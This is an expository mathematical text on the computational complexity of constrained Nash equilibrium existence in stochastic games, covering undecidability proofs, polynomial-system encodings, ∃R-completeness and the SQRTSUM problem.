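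Ummels and Wojtczak turn each machine into a ten-player game. Player 0 keeps the counters, Player 1 chooses the instructions, and the other eight players check the arithmetic. Each round of the game corresponds to one step of the machine.

1. Four of the watchers, two for each counter, can quit, which ends the game and makes Players 0 and 1 lose. The other four have their turn in the next round.
2. If nobody quits, chance sends the token to a gadget for counter 1 with probability 1/4 and to a gadget for counter 2 with probability 1/4. The game ends inside these gadgets, and Player 0 wins there.
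3. With the remaining probability of 1/2, the token goes to Player 1, who chooses the machine's next instruction, and a new round begins. If the machine has halted, Player 0 loses.

A game has finitely many nodes, so it can't have a separate node for every value of a machine's counter. Player 0 represents the value i by the probability 2⁻ⁱ. In the gadget, Player 0 can move to a marked node at once or first face one or more coin tosses, each of which ends the game half the time. If Player 0 faces i tosses, the probability of reaching the marked node is 2⁻ⁱ. Call this probability c in one round and c′ in the next. Then c′ should be c/2 if the machine adds 1 to the counter, 2c if it subtracts 1, and c if it leaves the counter alone.

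To make errors unprofitable, two watchers, A and B, check each of these updates. The game ends in this counter's gadgets with probability 1/2, and exactly one of A and B wins whenever it does, so their chances of winning add up to 1/2. A can quit for a payoff of 1/3, and B can quit for 1/6. These payoffs also add up to 1/2, so both are willing to stay only if A's chance of winning is exactly 1/3 and B's is exactly 1/6.

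The rewards in the gadgets tie A's chance to Player 0's arithmetic. If the instruction is to add 1, A wins within this round and the next with probability

1/4 − c/16 + c′/8.

The game survives both rounds with probability 1/4, and A's chance must then be 1/3 again. This gives the condition

1/3 = (1/4 − c/16 + c′/8) + 1/4 · 1/3,

which holds exactly when c′ = c/2. The gadgets for the other instructions have different rewards. They replace c′/8 with c′/16 if the counter should stay the same and with c′/32 if it should go down, which forces c′ = c and c′ = 2c.

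For example, suppose the counter goes from 0 to 1, so c = 1 and c′ should be 1/2. If Player 0 leaves c′ at 1 and makes no later mistakes, A's chance rises to 19/48 and B's falls to 5/48. B would get 8/48 by quitting, so B quits. If Player 0 instead sets c′ to 1/4, A's chance falls to 29/96. A would get 32/96 by quitting, so A quits. Each check spans two rounds, so each counter needs one pair of watchers for the even rounds and another for the odd rounds, which makes eight watchers in all.

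When the machine tests a counter, Player 1 chooses whether play continues as if the counter were 0, which is encoded as c = 1. If Player 1 claims that the counter is 0, the next gadget sets c′ to 1, and the check passes only if c is also 1. If Player 1 claims that it isn't 0, c′ must be 2c, which is impossible for c = 1 because no probability exceeds 1. Every claim must therefore be true in an equilibrium where Player 0 always wins.

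Player 1 would still like to lie. As long as nobody quits, Player 1 wins with probability at least 1/4 by claiming 0 and at most 1/6 by making the other claim. Player 1 therefore won't randomise between the two claims, and only a threat can make Player 1 admit that a counter isn't 0. The watchers know the machine's correct run and quit as soon as play departs from it, which leaves Player 1 with nothing.

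In any equilibrium where Player 0 wins with probability 1, play copies the machine's run step by step. If the machine halts, play has a positive chance, however small, of reaching that point, where Player 0 loses, so the machine must run forever. Conversely, if the machine runs forever, the players can follow its run and nobody gains by deviating, so the game has such an equilibrium. An algorithm that decides whether one exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

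Each round ends the game with probability at least 1/2, so play lasts at most two rounds on average. The strategies must still specify play in every possible round, so they contain the machine's entire infinite run. *Decision Problems for Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (2009) notes that the watchers' fractional payoffs are also essential. If the demands require each player to win or lose with certainty, an algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time.

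### Variations on the proof

The five-player version relies on pure strategies. Since Player 0 then cannot randomise between instructions, it can take over Player 1's choices, which reduces the number of players to nine. Das and colleagues also let the same watchers check both counters, which Player 0 stores as powers of 1/2 and powers of 1/3. An error in one counter can't cancel an error in the other, because only a whole number can be written both with a power of 2 and with a power of 3 as its denominator. This leaves Player 0 and four watchers.

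Finite memory requires a different argument. A computer can list all pure finite-memory profiles and test them one by one, so it will eventually confirm every yes answer for pure strategies. No such procedure can confirm that every non-halting machine never halts. Ummels and Wojtczak therefore reverse the condition, so that Player 0 can win with finite memory exactly when the machine halts. They add a third counter, with four watchers of its own, that goes up by 1 at every step. If the machine never halts, Player 0 has to keep track of an ever-growing number, which is impossible with finite memory. The problem therefore remains undecidable for finite-memory strategies when memory size has no bound set in advance.

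To remove the chance nodes, Ummels and Wojtczak make Player 0 toss the coins, and other players' threats to quit keep the tosses fair. Suppose that Player 0 should continue to the next round with probability 1/2 but does so with probability p. One new player can quit for 2 and another for 1, and they swap these options in the next round. If the game ends in this round, the first gets 3 and the second gets 0. If it continues, their expected payoffs are 1 and 2. The first stays only if 3 − 2p ≥ 2, and the second only if 2p ≥ 1, so p must be 1/2. Two more players enforce a fair choice between the counters, which brings the total to fourteen. In this version, Player 0's reward is negative if anyone quits or the machine halts and 0 otherwise, and the equilibrium must give Player 0 a payoff of at least 0.

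The players' randomisation is essential here. If players cannot randomise and there are no chance nodes, each strategy profile leads to a single terminal or to endless play, and the constrained existence problem can be solved in polynomial time.

For concurrent games, where players move simultaneously, it is even undecidable whether an equilibrium exists. Bouyer and colleagues give an example with none. One player hides beside a road and wants to run across it, while another waits with a single snowball. The hider wins by running while the thrower waits, or if the thrower throws before the hider runs. The thrower wins by throwing just as the hider runs. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 if neither ever acts.

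The hider can get a payoff as close to 1 as they like by running with a small enough probability in each round, so any equilibrium would have to give the hider exactly 1 and the thrower −1. But the thrower can always do better than −1. If the hider never runs, the thrower can wait forever and get 0. If the hider might run in some round, the thrower can throw in the first such round, with some chance of a hit.

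The snowball game can turn the question of whether some equilibrium meets a payoff requirement into the question of whether any equilibrium exists. Suppose that Player 0 first chooses between the fourteen-player game and the snowball game, where Player 0 takes no part and gets 0. No equilibrium can lead to the snowball game, but Player 0 would choose it if the fourteen-player game gave them a negative payoff. The combined game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the fourteen-player game has one that gives Player 0 at least 0.

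Bouyer and colleagues proved the same with three players, who see the current node but not the moves that led to it. If all rewards are non-negative, their result applies only when one player is also required to win with certainty, because in 2016 nobody knew of a concurrent game with such rewards and no equilibrium. Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues proved a related result for linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. They showed that no algorithm can decide whether a specification in this language holds with probability 1 in some pure equilibrium of a concurrent game with chance.

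### What stationary strategies miss

Ummels and Wojtczak also use their construction to show how much can be lost by limiting memory. They start with a one-state machine that adds 1 to its first counter forever. They then add an eleventh player, a gatekeeper, who moves first. The gatekeeper can end the game with a reward of 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, or let the ten-player game begin. In that game, the gatekeeper wins whenever Player 0 does.

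The gatekeeper can win for certain by ending the game, so they let the others play only if Player 0 is certain to win. For that, Player 0 has to carry out the machine's run exactly, which means reaching the marked node with probability 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. A profile with finite memory can produce only finitely many different probabilities, so it eventually fails a check. The gatekeeper therefore ends the game at once in every equilibrium with finite memory, and Player 0 always loses. With infinite memory, there is a pure equilibrium in which both Player 0 and the gatekeeper win with certainty. An equilibrium in which Player 0 wins therefore exists in unrestricted strategies but not in stationary ones.

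The problem is undecidable for finite memory in general, but Ummels and Wojtczak show that, for any fixed number k, an algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium with k memory states meets the demands. The algorithm makes k copies of every node, one for each memory state, and looks for a stationary equilibrium in the larger game. The stationary problem therefore covers every fixed amount of memory. Henzinger and Thejaswini consider the larger game too big for applications such as robot control. For games that are certain to end, they offer an algorithm that allows unrestricted memory but accepts approximate equilibria.

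Restricting players further, to positional strategies, would exclude some good equilibria for no gain in decidability. In another example from Ummels and Wojtczak, Player 1 and then Player 2 can leave the game, and Player 0 gets nothing if either does. If both stay, Player 0 wins and chooses which of the other two also wins. If Player 0 makes this choice without randomising, the player who is going to lose prefers to leave, however much memory the players have. If Player 0 tosses a fair coin, both are willing to stay, and the result is a stationary equilibrium in which Player 0 wins with certainty. Stationary strategies allow randomisation, and because a stationary profile is a finite list of probabilities, polynomial equations and inequalities can describe it completely.

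## How can the question be written as a system of polynomials?

The payoffs of a fixed stationary profile solve linear equations. If the probabilities are also unknown, the equations contain products of an unknown probability and an unknown payoff, so they become polynomial equations of degree 2. Ummels and Wojtczak used this to write the constrained existence problem as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities whose real solutions are exactly the stationary equilibria that meet the constraints.

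### The constraints

Their algorithm first guesses the set S of arrows that have positive probability. It needs this guess because payoffs can jump when a probability reaches 0. Once S is fixed, a graph search finds the nodes from which the token can reach a terminal, even though the probabilities are unknown.

The system then has three kinds of unknown. The probability that the token moves from v to w is p(v, w). Player i's expected payoff when play starts at v is rᵢ(v). The third unknown, bᵢ(v), stands for the best payoff that Player i could get from v by changing strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. If no reward is negative, these are all the constraints, with v₀ as the initial node:

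| Constraint | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| p(v, w) > 0 | arrows in S |
| p(v, w) = 0 | arrows outside S |
| the p(v, w) add up to 1 | each player's nodes |
| p(v, w) = the given probability | chance nodes |
| rᵢ(t) = uᵢ(t) | terminals |
| rᵢ(v) = 0 | nodes from which the arrows in S lead to no terminal |
| rᵢ(v) = Σ p(v, w) · rᵢ(w) | all other nodes |
| bᵢ(v) ≥ 0 | all nodes |
| bᵢ(t) = uᵢ(t) | terminals |
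| bᵢ(v) ≥ bᵢ(w) | every arrow from Player i's own nodes, in S or not |
| bᵢ(v) ≥ Σ p(v, w) · bᵢ(w) | nodes of chance and the other players |
| bᵢ(v₀) ≤ rᵢ(v₀) | every player |
| rᵢ(v₀) ≥ Lᵢ | every player |

Without the rule that r is 0 where no terminal can be reached, the system for the three-player cycle game would have a false solution in which everybody always passes and all the r and b values on the cycle are 1/3. Passing forever would then look like an equilibrium.

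The constraints on bᵢ ensure that it is at least the best deviation payoff, though it may be higher. Suppose Player i switches to another strategy, possibly one with memory. When Player i moves, bᵢ can't increase, and when chance or another player moves, it can't increase on average. The expected value of bᵢ at the token's position therefore never exceeds bᵢ(v₀). If play has ended, bᵢ equals Player i's reward, and otherwise it is at least 0. So the expected reward from plays that end within n moves is at most bᵢ(v₀) for every n, and the same bound holds for the whole game.

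The best deviation payoffs satisfy the constraints, so they are the smallest possible values of b. So the constraints have a solution with bᵢ(v₀) ≤ rᵢ(v₀) exactly when Player i cannot gain by deviating.

If rewards can be negative, the constraint b ≥ 0 is too strong, because a player who cannot avoid a loss has a negative best payoff. The constraint should apply only at nodes in groups where Player i can keep the token circulating forever, given the arrows that the others use. These groups can also be computed from S.

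The system is small. A game with N nodes, A arrows and m players has at most A + 2mN unknowns, and no polynomial has degree above 2.

### The five-node game, written out

In the five-node game, Player 1 passes with probability q at node a, and Player 2 then chooses (1, 1) with probability p and (0, 1) otherwise. Since b now stands for best payoffs, let c be the name of Player 2's node. With the demands (3/4, 1), the constraints for Player 1 are

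r₁(c) = p,  r₁(a) = (1 − q)/2 + q · r₁(c),

b₁(c) ≥ p,  b₁(a) ≥ 1/2,  b₁(a) ≥ b₁(c),

b₁(a) ≤ r₁(a),  r₁(a) ≥ 3/4.

The constraints for Player 2 are

r₂(c) = 1,  r₂(a) = q · r₂(c),

b₂(c) ≥ 1,  b₂(a) ≥ q · b₂(c),

b₂(a) ≤ r₂(a),  r₂(a) ≥ 1.

As before, the demands force q = 1 and p ≥ 3/4. Setting b₁(a) = b₁(c) = p and b₂(a) = b₂(c) = 1 then satisfies the remaining constraints, so the system has a solution for exactly these values of p and q.

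Each player can use either arrow or both, so there are nine possible guesses for S. Two of them lead to solutions. If Player 1 only passes and Player 2 uses both arrows, p can be anything from 3/4 up to but not including 1. If Player 2 uses only the arrow to (1, 1), then p = 1.

### Why payoffs and best payoffs are separate unknowns

Asadi and colleagues give a shorter system that uses a single unknown r for both purposes. It requires rᵢ(v) ≥ rᵢ(w) for every arrow from a node v of Player i to a node w. This makes each player's strategy optimal from every node, including nodes that the token never reaches. That is a condition for subgame perfection, which is stronger than the Nash condition.

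The variant of the five-node game with (0, 0) in place of (0, 1) shows the difference. If Player 1 stops and Player 2 plans to choose (0, 0), the profile is a Nash equilibrium but not subgame-perfect. With separate unknowns, b₂(c) must be at least 1, but b₂(a) ≥ q · b₂(c) only requires b₂(a) ≥ 0 because q = 0, so the profile satisfies the constraints. With one unknown, r₂(c) would have to be both 0, the payoff from Player 2's plan, and at least 1, the payoff from the other arrow, which is impossible.

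The shorter system may have no solution even when a stationary equilibrium exists. One example is the three-player cycle game that always starts with Player 1. A stationary profile that is optimal from every node would also be an equilibrium of the version with a random start, which has no stationary equilibrium.

Asadi and colleagues use their system to bound how small the probabilities in an equilibrium can be. Separate unknowns don't affect that bound, since they at most double the number of payoff unknowns and leave the degree at 2.

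### Membership in PSPACE and ∃R

For any guess S, Canny's algorithm decides with polynomial memory whether the system has a real solution. Trying every S in turn takes little extra memory, so the constrained existence problem is in PSPACE. This was Ummels and Wojtczak's upper bound.

To show that the problem is in ∃R, we need one polynomial system for the whole question. There can be exponentially many sets S, so joining their systems with "or" would make the formula too long. Instead, the guess can be part of the unknowns:

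1. Each arrow gets an extra unknown y with y² = y, so y is 0 or 1. If y = 1, the arrow is in S and its probability is positive. If y = 0, its probability is 0.
2. Each node gets a mark, which is also 0 or 1, and a real number called its height. Terminals have mark 1.
3. A non-terminal node with mark 1 must have an arrow in S to another marked node whose height is lower by at least 1. A node with mark 0 must have no arrow in S to a marked node.

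From a marked node, the token can follow arrows to ever lower heights. This route never repeats a node, so in a finite graph it ends at a terminal. The marked nodes are therefore exactly those from which the token can reach a terminal. The payoff r is 0 at unmarked nodes.

Hansen and Sølvsten reach the same conclusion through the machine model of Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale. ∃R is also the class of problems that these machines can solve in polynomial time when they may guess real numbers and calculate with them exactly. Such a machine can also guess S.

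Canny's bound was the best general upper bound for ∃R until the autumn of 2026. In June, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed as open whether ∃R lies in the counting hierarchy, which is contained in PSPACE. The hierarchy's first level, PP, consists of problems whose answer is yes exactly when more than half of the possible certificates pass a quick check. Algorithms at each higher level can use the level below to solve subproblems.

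*∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) gives a proof, written by ChatGPT, that ∃ℝ lies in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. A similar proof that OpenAI released on 6 October places it in the 26th. Meiburg's version first combines the system into one polynomial that is never negative and is 0 exactly at solutions. Adding a small term then leaves at most 5ⁿ points where the slope is zero, for a system with n unknowns. The system has a solution exactly when one of these points is real and the original polynomial is nearly 0 there. Testing this involves numbers with exponentially many digits, but any single digit can be computed within the counting hierarchy without writing out the rest.

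The constrained existence problem is therefore also in the fourth level. This is a sharper classification than PSPACE, but it doesn't give a fast algorithm.

### Hardness with two players

Ummels and Wojtczak also proved lower bounds, the first of which is that the problem is NP-hard with only two players. They turn a logical formula into a game that has a stationary equilibrium with payoffs of exactly 1 for Player 0 and 1/2 for Player 1 if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

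The game has a node for each variable Xᵢ and one for its negation. Chance sends the token to each of the two with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹. At each node, Player 0 effectively decides whether that variable or negation counts as true, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 1, or false, which gives 0. If Player 0 chose "true" with probability q, Player 1 would get q by playing on and 2q/(1 + q) by leaving. Leaving gives Player 1 more unless q is 0 or 1, and Player 0 would lose if Player 1 left, so Player 0 must decide without randomising.

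With probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, the token goes instead to a node for the whole formula. Chance then usually picks one of the clauses that must all be true, and Player 1 picks a statement in it, moving the token to that statement's node. Player 1's payoff from the formula node is 1 if every clause contains a true statement, and less than 1 otherwise. It is always positive because chance sometimes ends the game there with a win for both players.

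Nothing yet stops Player 0 from declaring both X₁ and its negation true. The probabilities take care of this. With two variables, Player 1's payoff is

a₁/4 + a₂/8 + c/8,

where aᵢ counts how many of Xᵢ and its negation Player 0 declares true, and c is now the payoff from the formula node. If the total is exactly 1/2, then 2a₁ + a₂ + c = 4. Since c is above 0 and at most 1, the only solution is a₁ = a₂ = c = 1. So exactly one of each pair is true, and the formula is satisfied.

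This version needs an upper bound on Player 1's payoff as well as a demand. Adding a third player who wins exactly when Player 1 loses removes the need for both. At the start, Players 1 and 3 can each leave for a payoff of 1/2, which makes Player 0 lose. If they stay, their payoffs add up to 1, so both stay only if each gets exactly 1/2. It is then enough to ask whether Player 0 can win with certainty.

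### A best equilibrium with irrational probabilities

The second lower bound uses a four-player game that depends on a given number s between 0 and 1. Rounds alternate between Player 1 and Player 2. In Player 1's rounds, play proceeds as follows:

1. Player 1 can quit for 1/2, and Player 0 then loses. Player 0 wins in every other case.
2. If Player 1 stays, chance ends the game with probability s, which pays 1/2 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 3.
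3. Otherwise, Player 0 either ends the game, which pays 1 to Player 1 and nothing to Player 3, or continues to the next round with probability x.

Player 2's rounds work the same way, with the players' roles swapped. If the game ends in one player's round, the other player gets nothing.

Player 3 makes no choices and benefits when Player 0 continues more often, because chance then has more opportunities to end the game. But Players 1 and 2 will quit if Player 0 continues too often. The best equilibrium for Player 3 has the same x in both kinds of round, and Players 1 and 2 are then willing to stay if

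(1 − s)x² − 2x + 1 ≥ 0, which means x ≤ 1/(1 + √s).

Player 3's payoff is s/(1 − (1 − s)x). It increases with x, and its largest possible value is √s.

For s = 1/2, Player 3 can get at most about 0.7071, and gets this maximum only if Player 0 continues with probability x = 2 − √2, which is irrational. If Player 3 demands 0.7, a rational probability such as x = 0.58 is enough, since any x from 4/7 to 2 − √2 works. If Player 3 demands 0.71, no equilibrium in which Player 0 wins for certain meets the demand.

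With a single game, it is easy to check whether a demand L is achievable, by comparing L² with s. Ummels and Wojtczak made this harder by combining several games. Let d₁, …, dₙ be positive integers with sum d, and let the i-th game have s = dᵢ/d², so that Player 3's best payoff in it is √dᵢ/d. Chance picks one of the n games with equal probability. Before that, Player 3 can leave for k/(nd), which makes Player 0 lose. Player 3 stays only if the average payoff from the games is at least as high. So there is a stationary equilibrium in which Player 0 wins with certainty exactly when

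√d₁ + … + √dₙ ≥ k.

Deciding whether this inequality holds for given integers is the SQRTSUM problem. The constrained existence problem is therefore at least as hard as SQRTSUM, even with four players. According to Hansen and Sølvsten, the same is true for deterministic games with eight players.

### Why SQRTSUM is hard to classify

The difficulty in solving SQRTSUM with a calculator is knowing how many digits to compute. For example, √6 + √57 is about 9.9993, so it takes a few decimal places to see that the sum is less than 10. Squaring gives an exact answer. The sum is at least 10 only if 63 + 2√342 ≥ 100, which means √342 ≥ 18.5, or 342 ≥ 342.25, which is narrowly false.

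Exact ties are easy to detect because, as Elder (2026) notes in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*, the sum can equal a whole number only if every dᵢ is a perfect square. Near-ties are harder to rule out. The standard lower bound on the difference between the sum and k comes from multiplying that difference by versions of it with other signs in front of the roots. The product is a nonzero whole number, so its absolute value is at least 1. But there can be 2ⁿ factors, as *Small sums of roots of unity* (2026) explains for the general problem, so one of them could still be extremely small. If no factor is larger than M in absolute value, the argument shows only that the difference is at least 1/M^(2ⁿ − 1). Ruling out a near-tie this close would take exponentially many digits.

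No one knows whether near-ties this close exist. Elder shows that SQRTSUM could be solved in polynomial time if the difference always had a known lower bound of 2^(−P), where P is a polynomial in the input size. The near-ties that mathematicians have constructed are much less extreme. Elder cites a 2024 theorem by Stefan Steinerberger that, for any fixed number n of roots of integers up to N, there are sums whose distance from a whole number shrinks like N^(−c · n^(1/3)) as N grows, for some constant c. Telling such a sum apart from the whole number takes a number of digits proportional to n^(1/3) · log N, far fewer than the standard bound allows.

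As of late November 2026, no polynomial-time algorithm for SQRTSUM was known. It was also not known whether the problem is in NP, according to *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026), which dates the problem to 1976. On 24 November, OpenAI released an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on the number of digits in the input. According to Elder, it doesn't solve SQRTSUM because linear constraints could express the comparison only if the square roots were already among the input numbers. An extension of the algorithm can handle one constraint of the kind that defines a square root, but the comparison needs one for each root.

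The upper bound on the complexity of SQRTSUM has improved, however. Eric Allender and colleagues had placed the problem in the counting hierarchy before Ummels and Wojtczak's paper appeared. Meiburg shows that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with access to a solver for problems in PP can solve it.

Researchers therefore often use SQRTSUM to show that a problem will be hard to classify. For example, *Convexity is overrated* (November 2026) used it for the problem of finding shortest paths on the surface of a four-dimensional polytope. Because SQRTSUM reduces to the stationary equilibrium problem, proving that this problem is in NP would also prove that SQRTSUM is, which nobody has managed in fifty years. In 2020, Hansen and Sølvsten showed that the equilibrium problem is as hard as any problem in ∃R, up to polynomial-time translation, by building games that can express any system of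 polynomial equations.

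## How does solving polynomial equations reduce to finding an equilibrium?

Hansen and Sølvsten proved that the constrained existence problem is ∃R-complete even for acyclic games with seven players and no negative rewards. The problem is in ∃R because polynomial constraints can describe a stationary equilibrium. A hardness proof must convert any system of polynomial equations, in polynomial time, into a game and payoff demands such that some stationary equilibrium meets the demands exactly when the equations have a real solution.

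The reduction turns the unknowns into probabilities that one player chooses. The game must be designed so that this player has to multiply the probabilities and add up the products, and so that some player can gain by deviating whenever the total isn't 0.

### Two threats fix a probability

The reduction reuses the watchers' pair of opposing threats from the undecidability proof. Suppose Player 1 chooses whether Player A or Player B receives a reward of 1. Before this choice, A can leave with a reward of x, and B can leave with a reward of 1 − x. Both stay only if Player 1 chooses A with probability exactly x. If Player 1 loses whenever A or B leaves, Player 1 must use that probability in every equilibrium in which Player 1 is certain to win.

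Hansen and Sølvsten replace the watchers' fixed payoffs for leaving, such as 1/3, with payoffs that depend on Player 1's behaviour. Leaving now takes the token to another node, v, where Player 1 again chooses between paying A and paying B. If Player 1 pays A with probability x at v, leaving is worth x to A and 1 − x to B. The two threats to leave therefore make Player 1 repeat the probability x, whatever its value.

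For example, suppose Player 1 pays A with probability 0.6 at v. If Player 1 pays A with probability 0.5 in the gadget, A leaves. If Player 1 pays A with probability 0.7 there, B leaves, because staying is worth 0.3 to B and leaving is worth 0.4. The game can copy an unknown this way to as many places as the equations need it.

### The equations to encode

The reduction starts from a special kind of polynomial system. The unknowns x₁, …, xₙ are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The set of all such points is the probability simplex. The polynomials q₁, …, q_ℓ are homogeneous and quadratic, which means that every term is a number times a product of two unknowns:

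q(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xᵢxⱼ.

We can assume the coefficients aᵢⱼ are fractions between −1 and 1, since dividing a polynomial by its largest coefficient in absolute value doesn't change its zeros. The question is whether some point of the simplex makes all the polynomials 0.

This looks much narrower than solving arbitrary polynomial systems, but it is still ∃R-complete. Four steps turn a general system into this form.

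1. **Make every equation quadratic.** An extra unknown can stand for each intermediate result, so that x³ = 2 becomes y = x² and xy = 2. Schaefer and Štefankovič, in *Fixed Points, Nash Equilibria, and the Existential Theory of the Reals*, extend this to whole formulas. They give each part of a formula an unknown that can be 0 only if that part is true. A product then expresses "or", and a sum of two squares expresses "and". A formula of length L needs at most 3L extra unknowns.
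2. **Shrink the solutions.** Solutions can be astronomically large, but Schaefer and Štefankovič prove that a solvable system of length L with n unknowns has a solution within distance 2^(L^(8n)) of the origin. The chain u₁ = 1/2, u₂ = u₁², u₃ = u₂² and so on produces a number u smaller than the reciprocal of this distance after only polynomially many steps. Replacing each unknown x with y/u and multiplying by u² keeps the equations quadratic. For instance, 3x² + 5x − 7 = 0 becomes 3y² + 5uy − 7u² = 0, and the new unknown y is tiny.
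3. **Make the unknowns non-negative.** Each y becomes the difference of two non-negative unknowns. The numbers in the chain add up to less than 0.82, and the others can be as small as necessary, so the total stays below 1.
4. **Make every term a product of two unknowns.** One more unknown takes up the difference between the total and 1. As all the unknowns now add up to 1, multiplying a term by their sum doesn't change its value. Multiplying constants by this sum twice, and linear terms once, gives every term degree 2.

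Take the equation y² − 4y + 2 = 0, where y must lie between 0 and 1. Its solutions are 2 + √2, which is too large, and 2 − √2, which is about 0.586. Set x₁ = y and x₂ = 1 − y. The equation becomes

x₁² − 4x₁(x₁ + x₂) + 2(x₁ + x₂)² = 0,

and the left side simplifies to 2x₂² − x₁². Dividing by −2 brings the coefficients into the range from −1 to 1 and gives

q(x) = x₁²/2 − x₂².

The only point of the simplex where q is 0 is x₁ = 2 − √2, x₂ = √2 − 1.

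### Choosing the unknowns

The game has seven players with the following tasks:

| Players | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | chooses the unknowns and copies them |
| 2 and 3 | check the copy of the first factor in each product |
| 4 and 5 | check the copy of the second factor |
| 6 and 7 | check that each polynomial is 0 |

The first gadget is the variable selection game. Chance moves the token to one of n nodes v₁, …, vₙ, each with probability 1/n. Player 1 owns all of them. At vᵢ, Player 1 chooses between two terminals, whose rewards for Players 1 to 7 are

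(0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0).

Let xᵢ be the probability with which Player 1 chooses the terminal that pays Players 2 and 4. The expected payoffs from vᵢ are then

(0, xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ, xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ, 0, 0).

Player 1 gets nothing either way and so has no reason to prefer one value of xᵢ to another. Each xᵢ can be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, so their sum s = x₁ + … + xₙ can be anything from 0 to n. Averaging over the n nodes gives the payoffs of the whole gadget:

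(0, s/n, 1 − s/n, s/n, 1 − s/n, 0, 0).

If Player 2 gets at least 1/n here and Player 3 gets at least 1 − 1/n, then s must equal 1, and the xᵢ form a point of the simplex.

### Multiplying two unknowns

The multiplication game takes two indices i and j, which may be equal, and a number α between 0 and 1. It uses the nodes vᵢ and vⱼ of the variable selection game as exits.

1. Player 2 can leave to vᵢ. If Player 2 stays, Player 3 can leave to vᵢ.
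2. If both stay, Player 1 either ends the game with rewards (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) or continues. Let c be the probability of continuing.
3. If Player 1 continues, Player 4 can leave to vⱼ. If Player 4 stays, Player 5 can leave to vⱼ.
4. If both stay, Player 1 chooses the terminal (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, α, 1 − α) with probability d and the terminal (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) otherwise.

Player 1 gets 1 if nobody leaves and 0 if anybody does. In an equilibrium where Player 1's payoff from this gadget is 1, nobody ever leaves. Player 2 then gets 1 exactly when Player 1 continues, and Player 3 gets 1 exactly when Player 1 stops, so their expected payoffs are c and 1 − c. Leaving would give them xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ, and neither can gain by leaving, so c must equal xᵢ.

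Once the token has passed Player 1's first choice, Players 4 and 5 are in the same position. They get d and 1 − d by staying, and xⱼ and 1 − xⱼ by leaving, so d = xⱼ. The outcomes then have these probabilities:

| Player 1's choices | Probability | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ends the game at the first choice | 1 − xᵢ | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| continues, then pays Player 4 | xᵢxⱼ | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, α, 1 − α) |
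| continues, then pays Player 5 | xᵢ(1 − xⱼ) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |

The expected payoffs are therefore

(1, xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ, xᵢxⱼ, xᵢ(1 − xⱼ), α · xᵢxⱼ, (1 − α) · xᵢxⱼ).

Players 6 and 7 share a reward of 1 that comes with probability xᵢxⱼ, and α sets their shares.

The argument for d = xⱼ assumes that the token sometimes reaches Player 4, which is false if xᵢ = 0. In that case, Player 3 could get 1 by leaving to vᵢ, so Player 1 must always stop at the first choice. The Nash condition then doesn't restrict Player 1's second choice, so d need not equal xⱼ. This doesn't matter, because xᵢxⱼ is 0 whatever xⱼ is, and Players 4 to 7 all get 0, as the formula requires.

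### Testing one polynomial

The polynomial evaluation game adds up the products. It begins with two more threats. Player 6 can leave for a payoff of 1/(2n²), and if Player 6 stays, Player 7 can leave for the same payoff. Everyone else gets 0 if either of them leaves. If both stay, chance picks a pair (i, j), each with probability 1/n², and the token enters the multiplication game for i and j with

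α = (1 + aᵢⱼ)/2.

Since aᵢⱼ lies between −1 and 1, α lies between 0 and 1. The shares of Players 6 and 7 add up to 1 and differ by aᵢⱼ, so the game can represent a negative coefficient without negative rewards by giving Player 7 the larger share.

Suppose again that Player 1's payoff is 1, so that nobody leaves. Player 6's payoff is the average of the payoffs in the n² multiplication games:

(1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 + aᵢⱼ)/2 · xᵢxⱼ = (s² + q(x))/(2n²).

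The term s² appears because the products xᵢxⱼ add up to s · s. In the same way, Player 7's payoff is (s² − q(x))/(2n²). The payoffs of all seven players are

(1, s/n, 1 − s/n, (s/n)², (s/n)(1 − s/n), (s² + q(x))/(2n²), (s² − q(x))/(2n²)).

If s = 1, Players 6 and 7 together expect a total of 1/n², and each can get half of that by leaving. Player 6 stays only if q(x) ≥ 0 and Player 7 only if q(x) ≤ 0, so both stay only if q(x) = 0.

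### The whole game

Chance moves first, sending the token to the variable selection game with probability 1/2 and to the evaluation game for each of the ℓ polynomials with probability 1/(2ℓ). All the multiplication games share the nodes v₁, …, vₙ. The token can pass from an evaluation game to a multiplication game and from there to some vᵢ, where the game ends after one more choice, so the graph has no cycles. The players own 6ℓn² + 2ℓ + n nodes in total, which is polynomial in the size of the system. For the single polynomial q(x) = x₁²/2 − x₂², this is 28 nodes.

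The demands are

L = (1/2, 1/n, 1 − 1/n, 0, 0, 0, 0).

**From an equilibrium to a solution.** Suppose a stationary equilibrium meets the demands. Player 1 gets 0 from the variable selection game and at most 1 from each evaluation game, and the token enters the evaluation games with total probability 1/2. To get 1/2 overall, Player 1 must get exactly 1 from every evaluation game. Therefore, nobody ever leaves, and the payoff formulas above hold.

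Players 2 and 3 then get s/n and 1 − s/n in every part of the game, and therefore overall. The demands are s/n ≥ 1/n and 1 − s/n ≥ 1 − 1/n, which together give s = 1, so x is in the simplex. Since Players 6 and 7 stay in every evaluation game, every polynomial is 0 at x.

Player 2's demand is redundant. If Players 6 and 7 both stay, adding their two conditions already gives 2s² ≥ 2, so s is at least 1. Player 3's demand then keeps s from exceeding 1.

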